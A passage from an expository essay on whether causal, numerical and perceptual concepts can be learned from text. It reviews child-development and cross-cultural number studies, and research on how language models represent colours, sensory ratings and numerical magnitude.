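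A three-second difference in looking is weak evidence from which to infer a belief about causes. These infants could not yet pick up a ball, but they had been watching people handle things for three months. If the inference is right, babies can begin to learn about causes by watching other people, and later extend that knowledge through their own actions.

### The blicket detector

None of this shows that a child can tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it. To test this, psychologists use the blicket detector, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It is a box that lights up and makes a sound when certain blocks, called blickets, are on top of it. The child has to work out which blocks are blickets. Since the word and the machine are both invented, she can't already know the answer.

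In a 2001 version by Gopnik and her colleagues, block A set off the machine by itself and block B did not. The experimenter then put both on together twice, and the machine lit up each time. The machine had therefore lit up two of the three times B was on it. A child who went by how often B and the light occurred together would probably call B a blicket, but three- and four-year-olds mostly said that A was a blicket and B wasn't. In comparison trials, a block failed once by itself and then worked twice by itself. The machine had again lit up two times out of three, but children generally called this block a blicket.

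Children could also act on what they had worked out. When both blocks were on the machine and the experimenter asked them to make it stop, they tended to take off A. This comes close to the standard for having the concept of causality, because they used evidence about an unfamiliar machine to decide how to intervene.

In these experiments, the child mostly watched while an adult chose the tests. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues let 85 children aged four and five choose their own tests on a virtual detector with three objects. Either of two blickets set off the detector for some children, but others had to use both at once. A child in the second group who tried the objects one at a time would see nothing happen and might wrongly conclude that none was a blicket.

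On average, children got the machine to light up in under 25 seconds and then kept testing it for minutes. They pressed the button between 9 and 15 times, depending on the group, and often repeated combinations they had already tried. In every group, they were more likely to call a real blicket a blicket than to call the other object one, though they made many mistakes. All the children ran their own tests, so the study can't show whether they would have learned less by watching someone else run them.

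Other work suggests that children can often learn about causes just by watching. Waismeyer and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment in which two-year-olds saw an adult do the same thing to two objects, only one of which produced an effect some distance away. The children then produced the effect themselves, without trial and error and without hearing any causal language.

Two-year-olds do have trouble recognizing causes when nobody acts. Bonawitz and colleagues (2010) showed toddlers a block that moved by itself and bumped into a base, which was connected to a toy that then came on. The toddlers learned to look towards the toy before it came on, but they didn't try pushing the block to start it. They did try if a person had moved the block, if the block touched the toy directly, or if the experimenter had described the events in causal words. So toddlers can know that one event predicts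 another without realizing that they could use the first to produce the second, and hearing a causal description can be enough for them to realize it.

To separate A from B, children need to know what happened when someone set each variable, and a written record of the four tests contains all of that information. This is more encouraging for learning from text than the idea that people must feel causes in their own muscles. Researchers have since given blicket tasks to language models. But the toddlers who benefited from causal words had already spent two years pushing things, and Bonawitz's experiment can't show what such words would convey to a learner who had never pushed anything.

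### Learning what "five" means

Language plays a larger part in learning exact number. A two-year-old who can recite "one, two, three, four, five" usually doesn't know what most of the words mean. Psychologists test this understanding with the Give-N task, which Karen Wynn developed. In the version used for *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* (2026), the experimenter puts a pile of 12 pebbles near the child and asks her to move a specific number of them to another place.

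Children in industrialised countries tend to go through the same stages as they learn number words. At about two and a half, a child gives one object when asked for one and a handful when asked for any other number, which makes her a one-knower. Some months later she also gets two right, then three, and sometimes four. Then, often between three and a half and four, she starts to count out any number she is asked for, as far as she can count. Psychologists call a child at this stage a cardinal-principle knower, because she understands that the last word of a count gives the size of the set.

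Children generally learn to recite the number words in order before they understand what the words mean. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (2022) reports that, like American children, children of the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, could almost always count aloud to a higher number than the number of objects they could correctly hand over when asked.

Susan Carey based her account of number learning in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) on this gap. In her account, the count list is at first an ordered string of sounds, like "eeny, meeny, miny, mo". The child gives meaning to the first few words by matching them to small sets she can hold in mind, using an ability infants already have to track up to about three individual things. She then notices that moving to the next word, as from "one" to "two", goes with adding one object. Finally, she generalises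 this into a rule that if counting a set ends at some word, adding one thing makes the count end at the next word. The rule gives "seven" a meaning even though she can't take in seven things at once.

Lance Rips and other critics replied that the child's evidence fits more than one rule. One, two and three could also belong to a system that goes up to ten and starts again, so she needs something else to rule out looping. Later experiments partly support this objection. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found that many children who could count out sets correctly couldn't say what number resulted from adding one object to a larger set. Children therefore seem to learn to count correctly before they grasp the successor principle, and they may need years of practice with numbers to get from one to the other.

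Carey's account is unusually favourable to a learner that has only text. On this account, most number words get their meaning from their place in the counting order, which a text-only model can learn. Only the first three or four depend on perceiving sets of things.

### People with few number words

If people need a count list to think about exact large numbers, adults without one should be unable to do so. The best-known test involves the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon, whose language has words for roughly one, roughly two and many. Peter Gordon (2004) asked Pirahã adults to lay out as many objects as he had, and their accuracy fell once there were more than about three. Their errors grew with the size of the set, as they would if the adults were estimating.

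Michael Frank and his colleagues disputed part of this in 2008. Their Pirahã participants could match larger sets exactly while the objects stayed in view, by putting down one object for each of the experimenter's, but made errors when the experimenter hid the set first. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora then found errors even with the objects in view, and argued in 2012 that Frank's participants had already been taught some number words. Both sides agree that Pirahã adults have trouble keeping an exact large number in mind, but they disagree about whether people without number words can understand that two large sets match exactly.

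The Pirahã also lack money, schools and much reason to count, so either their culture or their language could explain the result. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by studying four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language and communicated with gestures of their own, called homesign. These adults lived among people who count, held jobs and used money. When they held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, they were often wrong above three, though usually close. They also made mistakes when matching sets, which required no communication.

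This counts against the view that people learn arithmetic from handling collections of things. These adults could see and use their hands, and had handled collections for decades. Four people is a small sample, and growing up without a shared language affects much besides number. But experience with objects was apparently not enough for them to learn arithmetic, even in a society where numbers are widely used.

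The Tsimane' allow a cleaner comparison, since their language has words for large numbers but some adults know more of them than others. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, gave 30 adults a matching task and estimated where each switched from exact answers to approximate ones. Everyone switched at or below the highest number they could count to. Adults who could not count to 20 began to estimate below 20, though they shared a language and society with people who went on matching exactly.

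Adults who can count higher may also have had more schooling or more practice with quantities, so this is still a correlation. But general ability or practice would not obviously explain why the limit falls at the last number word a person knows.

Other findings suggest that aids other than words can help people handle exact numbers. Brian Butterworth and colleagues tested Indigenous Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for exact large numbers. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports that these children did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne, but by using the objects' positions. A child who rebuilds a pattern piece by piece can get the number right without representing it. In an MIT news release that Medical Xpress (2022) republished, Gibson, one of the researchers who tested the Tsimane', said that people need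 some independent way to represent numbers above about four, and that fingers could serve instead of words.

Number words and finger counting can also be hard to separate. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) studied 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with 20 number words. The expression for ten means roughly "our hands are complete", and the one for twenty "our feet are complete". When counting, people matched objects to their fingers and then looked down at their toes. They correctly reproduced a row of up to 20 blocks on about 97% of trials, and a series of recorded knocks, which they could not go back and check, on about 88 to 92%. The researchers didn't test them above 20, so the study doesn't show what happens beyond their count list.

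The homesigners also used their fingers for numbers, but did not get exact results. Fingers seem to help most when people use them in a fixed order, one for each object, which is what a count list provides. For approximate number, however, Awetý speakers were about as good as Brazilian Portuguese speakers at judging which of two colours had more dots, and babies can make such judgements before they know any words.

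Across the three concepts, human evidence therefore gives the most support to learning exact large numbers from text. These numbers depend on an ordered set of symbols and a rule for using them, both of which are abundant in writing. Everyone who has learned to count also had small sets of real things to start from, so no study of people can test whether counting can be learned without them. But the items counted don't have to be visible or solid. A child can count the days until her birthday, and a reader can count the names in a list.

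## What text records about the perceived world and what models recover

People write out the number words in order, but they leave much of what they perceive unstated. Few people have a reason to write that orange looks more like red than like blue. A text-only model could learn this anyway, because what people see affects which words they use together. Flames are often red or orange and seldom blue, so "red" and "orange" tend to appear near the same words. A system that learns to predict words from their neighbours gives the two words similar vectors, and the distances between its vectors come to reflect how things look. Researchers call this distributional learning.

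### From word counts to colours

Suppose a small collection of texts mentions four colours near three other words. These counts are invented:

| | flame | lemon | sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| orange | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| yellow | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| blue | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Each row is a vector. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, **u**·**v** / (|**u**||**v**|). With counts like these, the cosine is 1 if two words have neighbours in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. For red and orange it is (8×6 + 1×4 + 2×2) / (√69 × √56), or 0.90. Subtracting that from 1 gives a distance of 0.10.

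The perceptual distances come from CIELAB, a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. Here they are for the standard screen versions of the four colours, with ranks in brackets:

| Pair | Distance in text | Distance in CIELAB |
|---|---|---|
| orange, yellow | 0.18 (2) | 53 (1) |
| red, orange | 0.10 (1) | 61 (2) |
| red, yellow | 0.51 (3) | 114 (3) |
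| red, blue | 0.56 (4) | 176 (4) |
| orange, blue | 0.57 (5) | 199 (5) |
| yellow, blue | 0.70 (6) | 235 (6) |

The two columns use different units, but their ranks can be compared. The text reverses the two closest pairs and puts the other four in the right order. If *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* is the number of pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

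This method is called representational similarity analysis, or RSA. It can compare any two systems that represent the same items, such as a language model and a person, because it uses only the distances between items within each system. To check whether a match could be due to chance, a researcher shuffles the names on one side and repeats the calculation. Here, the correct assignment gives the best match of the 24 ways to assign four names, but that would happen by chance one time in 24, so real studies need more words.

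In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found that the distances between colour terms in early language models corresponded significantly to distances in CIELAB. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones, which fits other research suggesting that people communicate about warm colours more precisely.

Newman's objection also applies to RSA. A model that used "red" for blue and shifted every other colour to match could have the same distances between colours, so a good RSA score is evidence about how the model relates colours to each other, not about which colours its words refer to.

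### Directions in a grid of digits

A model that has already learned how words relate to one another might need only a few examples to connect them to something outside language. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, using GPT-2 models of four sizes and the much larger GPT-3. They gave the models miniature worlds, each a grid of 0s containing a single 1, and asked them to name the position of the 1. The prompt showed solved examples for some directions, such as north and east, and then asked about others, such as south and west. They ran similar tests with "left" and "right", and with colour names paired with the three numbers that define a colour on a screen.

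The models might have seen such grids and colour codes on the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. After a quarter turn clockwise, for example, a 1 at the right edge is "north" and a 1 at the bottom is "east". A model that has only memorised ordinary maps will give wrong answers here, but one that has learned how the directions relate can infer that the left edge must be "south". As a further control, Patel and Pavlick assigned the names at random, which left no structure from which to infer the answers.

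GPT-3 gave the right name for directions and colours missing from its examples this often:

| | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among words of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

Rotation barely affected GPT-3's success, but random naming removed most of it, so the model was probably using the relations among the words. GPT-3 was still wrong most of the time, though it named 60% of the compass directions correctly when three attempts counted. The GPT-2 models did little better than guessing, even for directions they had just seen examples of.

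This gives some support to the idea that text can provide most of the grounding, with only a few links needed from the senses. But the grids were also text, so GPT-3 learned to connect "north" with a pattern of digits, and Harnad could fairly say that it had connected symbols with more symbols.

### Ratings of 4,400 words

Colours and directions form unusually tidy systems. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider vocabulary by comparing how people and four models rated 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two published collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine something is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience something through each of six senses (the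 usual five and sensations from inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body.

The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions. When they asked the models how much they experienced things through sensing or moving, the models' output stated that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience those things. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts what people report about their experience.

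On most of the seven Glasgow scales, the models' ratings correlated above 0.5 with average human ratings, and GPT-4 reached 0.93 for pleasantness. Agreement was lower for the senses and for movement. As a benchmark, the researchers also measured how well individual people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the Glasgow scales (seven scales and four models), they found no evidence that the model agreed with individual people less than they agreed with each other. This was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, all six involving GPT-4.

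The researchers then applied RSA, treating each word's ratings as a vector. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score highly for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance count too. In the two OpenAI models, similarity to people was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, and 0.21 lower for movement. In the two Google models, it was about 0.24 lower for the senses and 0.22 lower for movement. The overall results therefore fit a steady decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor ratings better than the results for either family of models do.

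All of these models are now old. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May and June 2023, and the Google models were PaLM 2 and the first version of Gemini.

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and they improved most over GPT-3.5 and PaLM on the scales most closely tied to vision. The strength of a scale's link to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% in Gemini's. Qihui Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to isolate the effect of the images because they had little information about how the companies trained the models. In a supplementary test, they also found that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so a model may not need images to reach that level.

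None of the 18 scales tests quantity, causality or object permanence. Predicting that people associate "push" with their arms is different from predicting what happens to a cup when someone pushes it.

### Missing from text, or present and unused?

A model could rate sensory words badly because text doesn't contain the information, or because the model has the information but doesn't use it when it answers. Only the first explanation would suggest that the model needs senses.

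Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, tested what text contains using a linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model. They collected human ratings of words on the same 11 sensory and motor dimensions, then fitted the regression to predict those ratings from word vectors that another team had derived from Chinese web pages and news. Vectors were available for 2,859 of the words. On words the regression had not been fitted to, its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.62 on average, from 0.78 for vision down to 0.39 for taste. For "breakfast", people rated taste 4.5 out of 5 and the regression predicted 3.0.

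The regression's average of 0.62 equals the average agreement between the new human ratings and those from an earlier Chinese study, on the words the two studies share. The two figures come from different sets of words, but they suggest that text predicts these ratings about as well as another group of people does. Like any probe, though, the regression doesn't show that a model would use this information unprompted.

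Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, predicted English ratings from word vectors and reached the opposite conclusion about taste. Their errors were smallest for taste and smell, which they took to mean that text captures these senses well. More likely, the errors were small because most words have almost nothing to do with taste, so a prediction near zero is usually close. In the Chinese study, more than 80% of words scored below 1 for taste and smell. A model can therefore have a small average error and still be poor at telling which of two foods people associate more strongly with taste.

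*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) provides evidence that language models have information they don't use. The researchers asked 21 models for four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "justice", a person might mention a courtroom or the anger of being cheated, while a model might offer "fairness" and "law". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories (senses and movement, feelings, social life, and verbal association) and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer feelings. The best correlation with people was about 0.37, while the researchers estimated that the correlation between two groups of people would be 0.97.

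The people in the original study worked in German and the models in English, which may explain part of the difference. But a second experiment with different words and people found a similar gap. Neither larger models nor models with vision did better. For example, the text-only version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.37 and its version with vision scored 0.27. Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts, but this seems too strong, since the best model reached only 0.53 on concrete words, against more than 0.9 between groups of people.

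When the researchers asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, the best average correlation with people rose to 0.76. The paper estimates the highest achievable score as either 0.89 or 0.78, so the best model was either fairly close to the limit or almost at it. Qwen3 8B, without vision, scored 0.81 on the sensory dimensions, which suggests that much of the sensory weakness found in 2023 has disappeared, although the words and scales were different. Models remained weaker on movement, which had only one scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.58 on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12.

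Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two small Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's vectors into many separate features. Some features matched human ratings better than the models' own answers did. This is fairly direct evidence that the models contain information their answers don't reflect, though only for these two models. Matches were weaker for space, time and quantity.

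Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, can bring out some of this information. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human sensory and motor ratings. On a test set of 1,572 English words, its RSA match with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English words and their scores. Training on only the Dutch sensory ratings also improved the motor ratings, from 0.11 to 0.35.

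These gains came from training on more numbers that people had produced by drawing on their own experience, so they don't mean that the model acquired anything like a sense of touch. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how people use the rating scale. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how visual things are correlated with people's at −0.08, although it accepts images and the older GPT-4 had done well on vision. It is unlikely that the model lacked information about which words name visible things. The training also transferred poorly between formats. When Minghua Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the same kind of information, its ratings barely improved.

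Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of images and prompted them to imagine seeing what each caption described. They compared the language models' vectors with those of a vision model given only the images. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten nearest captions in the language model and the ten nearest images in the vision model, and counted how many items the two lists shared.

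An instruction to "see" increased the language model's overlap with a model trained on images, and an instruction to "hear" did the same with a model trained on sounds. One caption named only a dish, nasi goreng Pattaya. Without the instruction to "see", the model wrote about the dish's origins, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. With it, the model described fried rice and omelette, and the nearest neighbours were other foods.

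The effect appeared only when the model wrote a continuation, because the researchers averaged the vectors over the words it wrote. Removing the sensory words from these continuations reduced the match. Adding random visual words to the captions also reduced it, so the descriptions had to suit the scene. The practical benefit was small. The visual instruction raised a Qwen3 model's score on yes-or-no questions about captioned images from 64.8 to 67.1. But the result is another reason to be careful with negative findings about any concept.

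Some information seems to be scarce in text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied the version of Llama 3 70B trained only to predict text. They gave it definitions of everyday objects and used its vectors to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limits any predictor to about 68%. The predictions were least accurate when people had chosen by colour or texture.

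The researchers also used a regression to try to recover the dimensions behind people's choices from the model's vectors. The regression could have found information that the model had but wasn't using, but it also did worst on colour, followed by texture and shape. Ningyu Xu and colleagues compare this with people born blind, who differ most from sighted people in what they know about animals' colours. They suggest that language may be an inefficient source of such information, or may not contain it at all. So general facts, such as that people see and taste lemons, seem much easier to get from text than what a particular thing looks like.

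### How a model links a word to a scene

These studies compare whole patterns of vectors and don't show how a model connects a word to the situation it describes. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to watch this connection form. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes about what is happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave each word one token for the notes and an unrelated one for speech, so the model had to learn that "book" in a note was connected to "book" in speech, much as if the notes were in a foreign language.

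To test the link, they gave the model a note that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this". They compared the model's surprisal (its loss) on the spoken word "book" with its surprisal on the same word when the note mentioned a toy instead. Across 100 nouns, the matching note made the spoken word increasingly easier to predict as training went on. How often the two tokens had occurred near each other explained much of this advantage early in training but less of it later, even though the advantage kept growing.

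The researchers traced the link to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a 12-layer model, about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from the note to the point just before the spoken word. Switching them off raised average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, making the right word roughly half as likely. Switching off the same number of other heads had almost no effect. An older kind of network, which compresses everything it has read into one running summary, did not learn the link.

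Shuyu Wu and colleagues call this the emergence of symbol grounding, but they acknowledge that the version with written notes can also be seen as linking symbols to one another, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call relational grounding. When the researchers replaced the notes with photographs, they found a smaller advantage and heads that worked in a similar way. The mechanism therefore seems to be a general lookup that works on whatever input the model receives.

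A text-only model could use the same kind of lookup to find the sentence about where Anna put her ball, but it would need more than lookup to work out where the ball is after someone moves the cup.

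## Quantity in models trained on text

A language model receives the numeral 8 as a token with an arbitrary code number. Nothing in that code marks 8 as closer to 9 than to 2, so if a text-only model treats it that way, it must have learned to from how people use numerals. People write numerals in order in lists, use them in prices and dates, and call for 2 or 3 eggs in a recipe but not 200.

### How models arrange numbers

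AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for a number line inside six models. They gave each model a few equations such as 57=57, followed by a new number and an equals sign, and saved the vector at the final equals sign. They then projected the vectors onto a single line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction along which the vectors vary most, while partial least squares (PLS) picks the direction that best follows the numbers' values.

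If a model spaced numbers evenly, the gap between 1,000 and 10,000 would be ten times the gap between 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the two gaps would be equal. With PCA, each gap was between 0.5 and 1.3 times the one before, depending on the model, so the spacing was close to logarithmic. With PLS, each gap was at least about twice the one before in five of the six models. How compressed the spacing looks therefore depends on the direction a researcher measures along, even when the vectors are the same.

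Other studies disagree more sharply about how models encode numbers. Fangwei Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes to recover a number's value and concluded that the encoding is linear. Amit Levy and Mor Geva found that models place each digit on its own circle, with 9 next to 0, like a clock face with ten hours. The number 785 would then be represented as three separate positions rather than one quantity. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) attributes much of the conflict to method.

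Several of these findings could be true together, as a spiral staircase illustrates. Height above the floor is enough to work out which step a person is standing on, although the path is not straight. From above, the staircase looks like a circle. If each step rises less than the one below it, height is a compressed measure of the number of steps.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, tracks the number of characters on a line of text. A linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but the vectors for successive counts lay on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that a model stores numbers along a straight line.

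Numerals are also strings of characters, and models partly treat them that way. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance and with edit distance, the number of characters that must be changed, added or deleted to turn one string into another. Turning 200 into 100 takes one change, and turning it into 199 takes three. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Labelling the numbers as integers in the prompt reduced the influence of edit distance but did not remove it.

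This can lead to wrong decisions. In one test, models had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a compound's target concentration of 785. The first shares more digits with the target, but the second is much closer. On problems like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time, and 47% of the time with five-digit numbers. The corresponding error rates were 11% and 19% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.02% and 0.4% for GPT-4o. The confusion is therefore weak evidence about how competent a strong model can be. It is better evidence about how closely a model's understanding of quantity resembles a person's, since it is hard to imagine a person who understands concentrations choosing 685.

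### Why number frequencies favour a logarithmic scale

One explanation for logarithmic spacing is efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited capacity should use more of it for common inputs than for rare ones. Small numbers are far more common in text than large ones. Suppose that the number *n* appears with a frequency *f*(*n*) proportional to 1/*n*, and that a system has only ten internal levels for the numbers from 1 to about 1,000. A level that is rarely active carries little information, so the system does best if it uses all ten equally often.

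Let *w*(*n*) be the width of the level that covers *n*, meaning how many numbers share it. The system uses that level with a probability of roughly *f*(*n*)*w*(*n*). This product is the same at every level only if *w*(*n*) is proportional to 1/*f*(*n*), and therefore to *n*. The levels should therefore get wider in proportion to the numbers they cover, as in 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on up to 512–1,023. The system would use these levels nearly equally often, since the sum of 1/*n* is 0.73 for 8–15 and 0.70 for 64–127.

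Now let *r*(*n*) be a number's position on the internal scale. It rises by one level for every *w*(*n*) numbers, so

d*r*/d*n* = 1/*w*(*n*) = *c*/*n*, which gives *r*(*n*) = *c* ln *n* + constant.

That is a logarithmic scale. Suppose the noise is the same everywhere on it, and the system can tell two numbers apart only when their positions differ by at least δ. The condition is then

*c* ln(*n*₂/*n*₁) ≥ δ, or *n*₂/*n*₁ ≥ e^(δ/*c*).

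Only the ratio matters, so the Weber fraction, e^(δ/*c*) − 1, is the same for small and large numbers. If δ is a quarter of the distance between a number and its double, the required ratio is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. The Weber fraction is then about 0.19, and telling 100 from 119 is as hard as telling 500 from 595.

Brains have reason to economise because neurons use energy and can fire only so fast. A language model doesn't have these constraints, so Cacioli asked whether the frequencies alone are enough. In 500,000 web documents containing about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, frequency fell as *n* to the power −0.77. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/*n*. By the derivation above, though, an exponent of −0.77 would make *r*(*n*) proportional to *n* to the power 0.23, a compressed scale but not a logarithmic one. The Weber fraction at 1,000 would be only about a third of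 that at 10.

### A logarithmic scale that may go unused

Cacioli preregistered hypotheses and tested them on two text models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, Cacioli averaged the number's vectors across five short sentences, then measured the distance between every pair of averages. The procedure was the same for 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 physical distances, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

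The distances between vectors fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of magnitude and 16 later layers. Their rank correlation with the logarithmic scale ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. A power curve fitted to the numbers had an exponent of about 0.01, which is practically logarithmic and much more compressed than the 0.23 that the web frequencies would predict. Number frequency may therefore be only part of the explanation, and Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence for it is correlational, since nobody changed the frequencies and retrained a model.

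Numeral length and word rarity do not fully explain the pattern. The logarithm of a number's size accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distance, and the number of digits for 8–15%. Nouns matched to the numerals for frequency showed no such gradient.

Behaviour was much less consistent. Cacioli asked the models which of two differently worded quantities was larger, such as three dozen or twenty-eight. Llama was right 75% of the time when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by 5%, and 89% when it was three times as large. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. Cacioli later added a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, as an exploratory test. Its estimate was 0.18, but the confidence interval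 (0.04 to 1.53) was so wide that this is weak evidence.

Even Llama's result is less human than its Weber fraction of 0.20 suggests. By the standard formula for the approximate number sense, a person with that Weber fraction would be right about 57% of the time when two quantities differed by 5%, and over 99% of the time when one was three times the other. Llama was more accurate than that on the close pairs and less accurate on the widely separated ones. Many of its errors may have come from misreading expressions such as "three dozen" rather than from how close the quantities were.

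Both models performed at chance on durations and distances, with 47–50% correct, even though their vectors were arranged in an orderly way. But the questions mixed units, so a model might have to compare one year with 200 days. The models' vectors for equal amounts in different units were less alike than their vectors for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes.

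Mistral also scored exactly 50% on plain numerals because its choices followed the order of the options, while Llama scored 99.9%. The version of Llama without instruction training had equally clear logarithmic spacing but scored 50% on the worded quantities because it could not follow the instruction to compare them. These performance failures are weak evidence about what the models could do if asked in another way.

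To test whether the models use the logarithmic arrangement, Cacioli pushed their vectors along the direction that best followed the logarithm of magnitude, and compared the effect on the answers with the effect of pushing them in random directions. In Llama's layer 5, where the arrangement was only moderately clear, a push along this direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a random push. In layer 23, where the arrangement was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The two ratios differed much less in Mistral, at 2.9 and 2.3.

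The layers with the clearest number line therefore seem to contribute little to Llama's comparisons. But the direction came from fitting 4,096 weights to 26 numbers, which guarantees a perfect fit and allows many other directions to fit equally well. Shifting activations along a straight line could also miss information that the model stores along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

### Comparing numerals without senses or text

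Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a model of about 300 million parameters without any text. For each training sequence, a program built a new system by randomly wiring together 8 to 32 variables and choosing equations for how they affect one another. At every step, it turned the variables' states into one of 256 symbols. Because each system was new, the model could predict the next symbol only by working out the system's rules from the symbols so far. The researchers then froze the weights and put numerals in the prompt.

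When the prompt counted upward from 2, the model soon produced the next numeral correctly. By the time the numerals had three digits, it could handle steps without a carry, such as 342 to 343. It could handle steps with one carry only once the numerals had four digits, and steps across a run of nines, such as 12,399 to 12,400, only once they had five. The rule for producing the next numeral is about notation, and a car's odometer also follows it.

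In another test, the prompt listed 8,192 pairs of three-digit numerals, named the larger in each, and then gave a new pair. The model's accuracy was 97% when one number was half the other and 68% when the ratio was 14 to 15. On questions about whether the sum of two numerals exceeded a third numeral, accuracy fell from 93% to 62% as the sum and the third numeral became closer in value.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich compare this with the number sense of preschool children. The results for comparing pairs have a simpler explanation. A learner could look only at the first digits and guess when they match. When one three-digit number is twice another, their first digits always differ, so this learner is always right. At a ratio of 14 to 15, about 65% of pairs share a first digit if the numbers are evenly spread. The learner gets the other 35% right plus half of the 65%, which comes to 68%. The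 model also scores 68%, so its errors at close ratios need not involve any sense of magnitude. The sums are harder to explain this way because no single numeral's first digit gives the answer.

The experiment shows that a learner can pick up the order of numerals from examples without having senses or being trained on text. It still needs the examples, and in this experiment the prompt contained both human notation and the correct answers. The experiment also weakens the case for treating a ratio effect, in this model or in Llama, as a sign of a human-like number sense.

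### Counting the characters on a line

Gurnee and colleagues give the most detailed account so far of how a language model counts things, which is a different ability from ordering numerals. Much of the text on the web has a maximum line width, so a model that predicts it well has to predict where each line will break. In one of their examples, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is either "aluminum" or "tin". Only "tin" fits, but the model receives a list of token numbers, not lines or characters.

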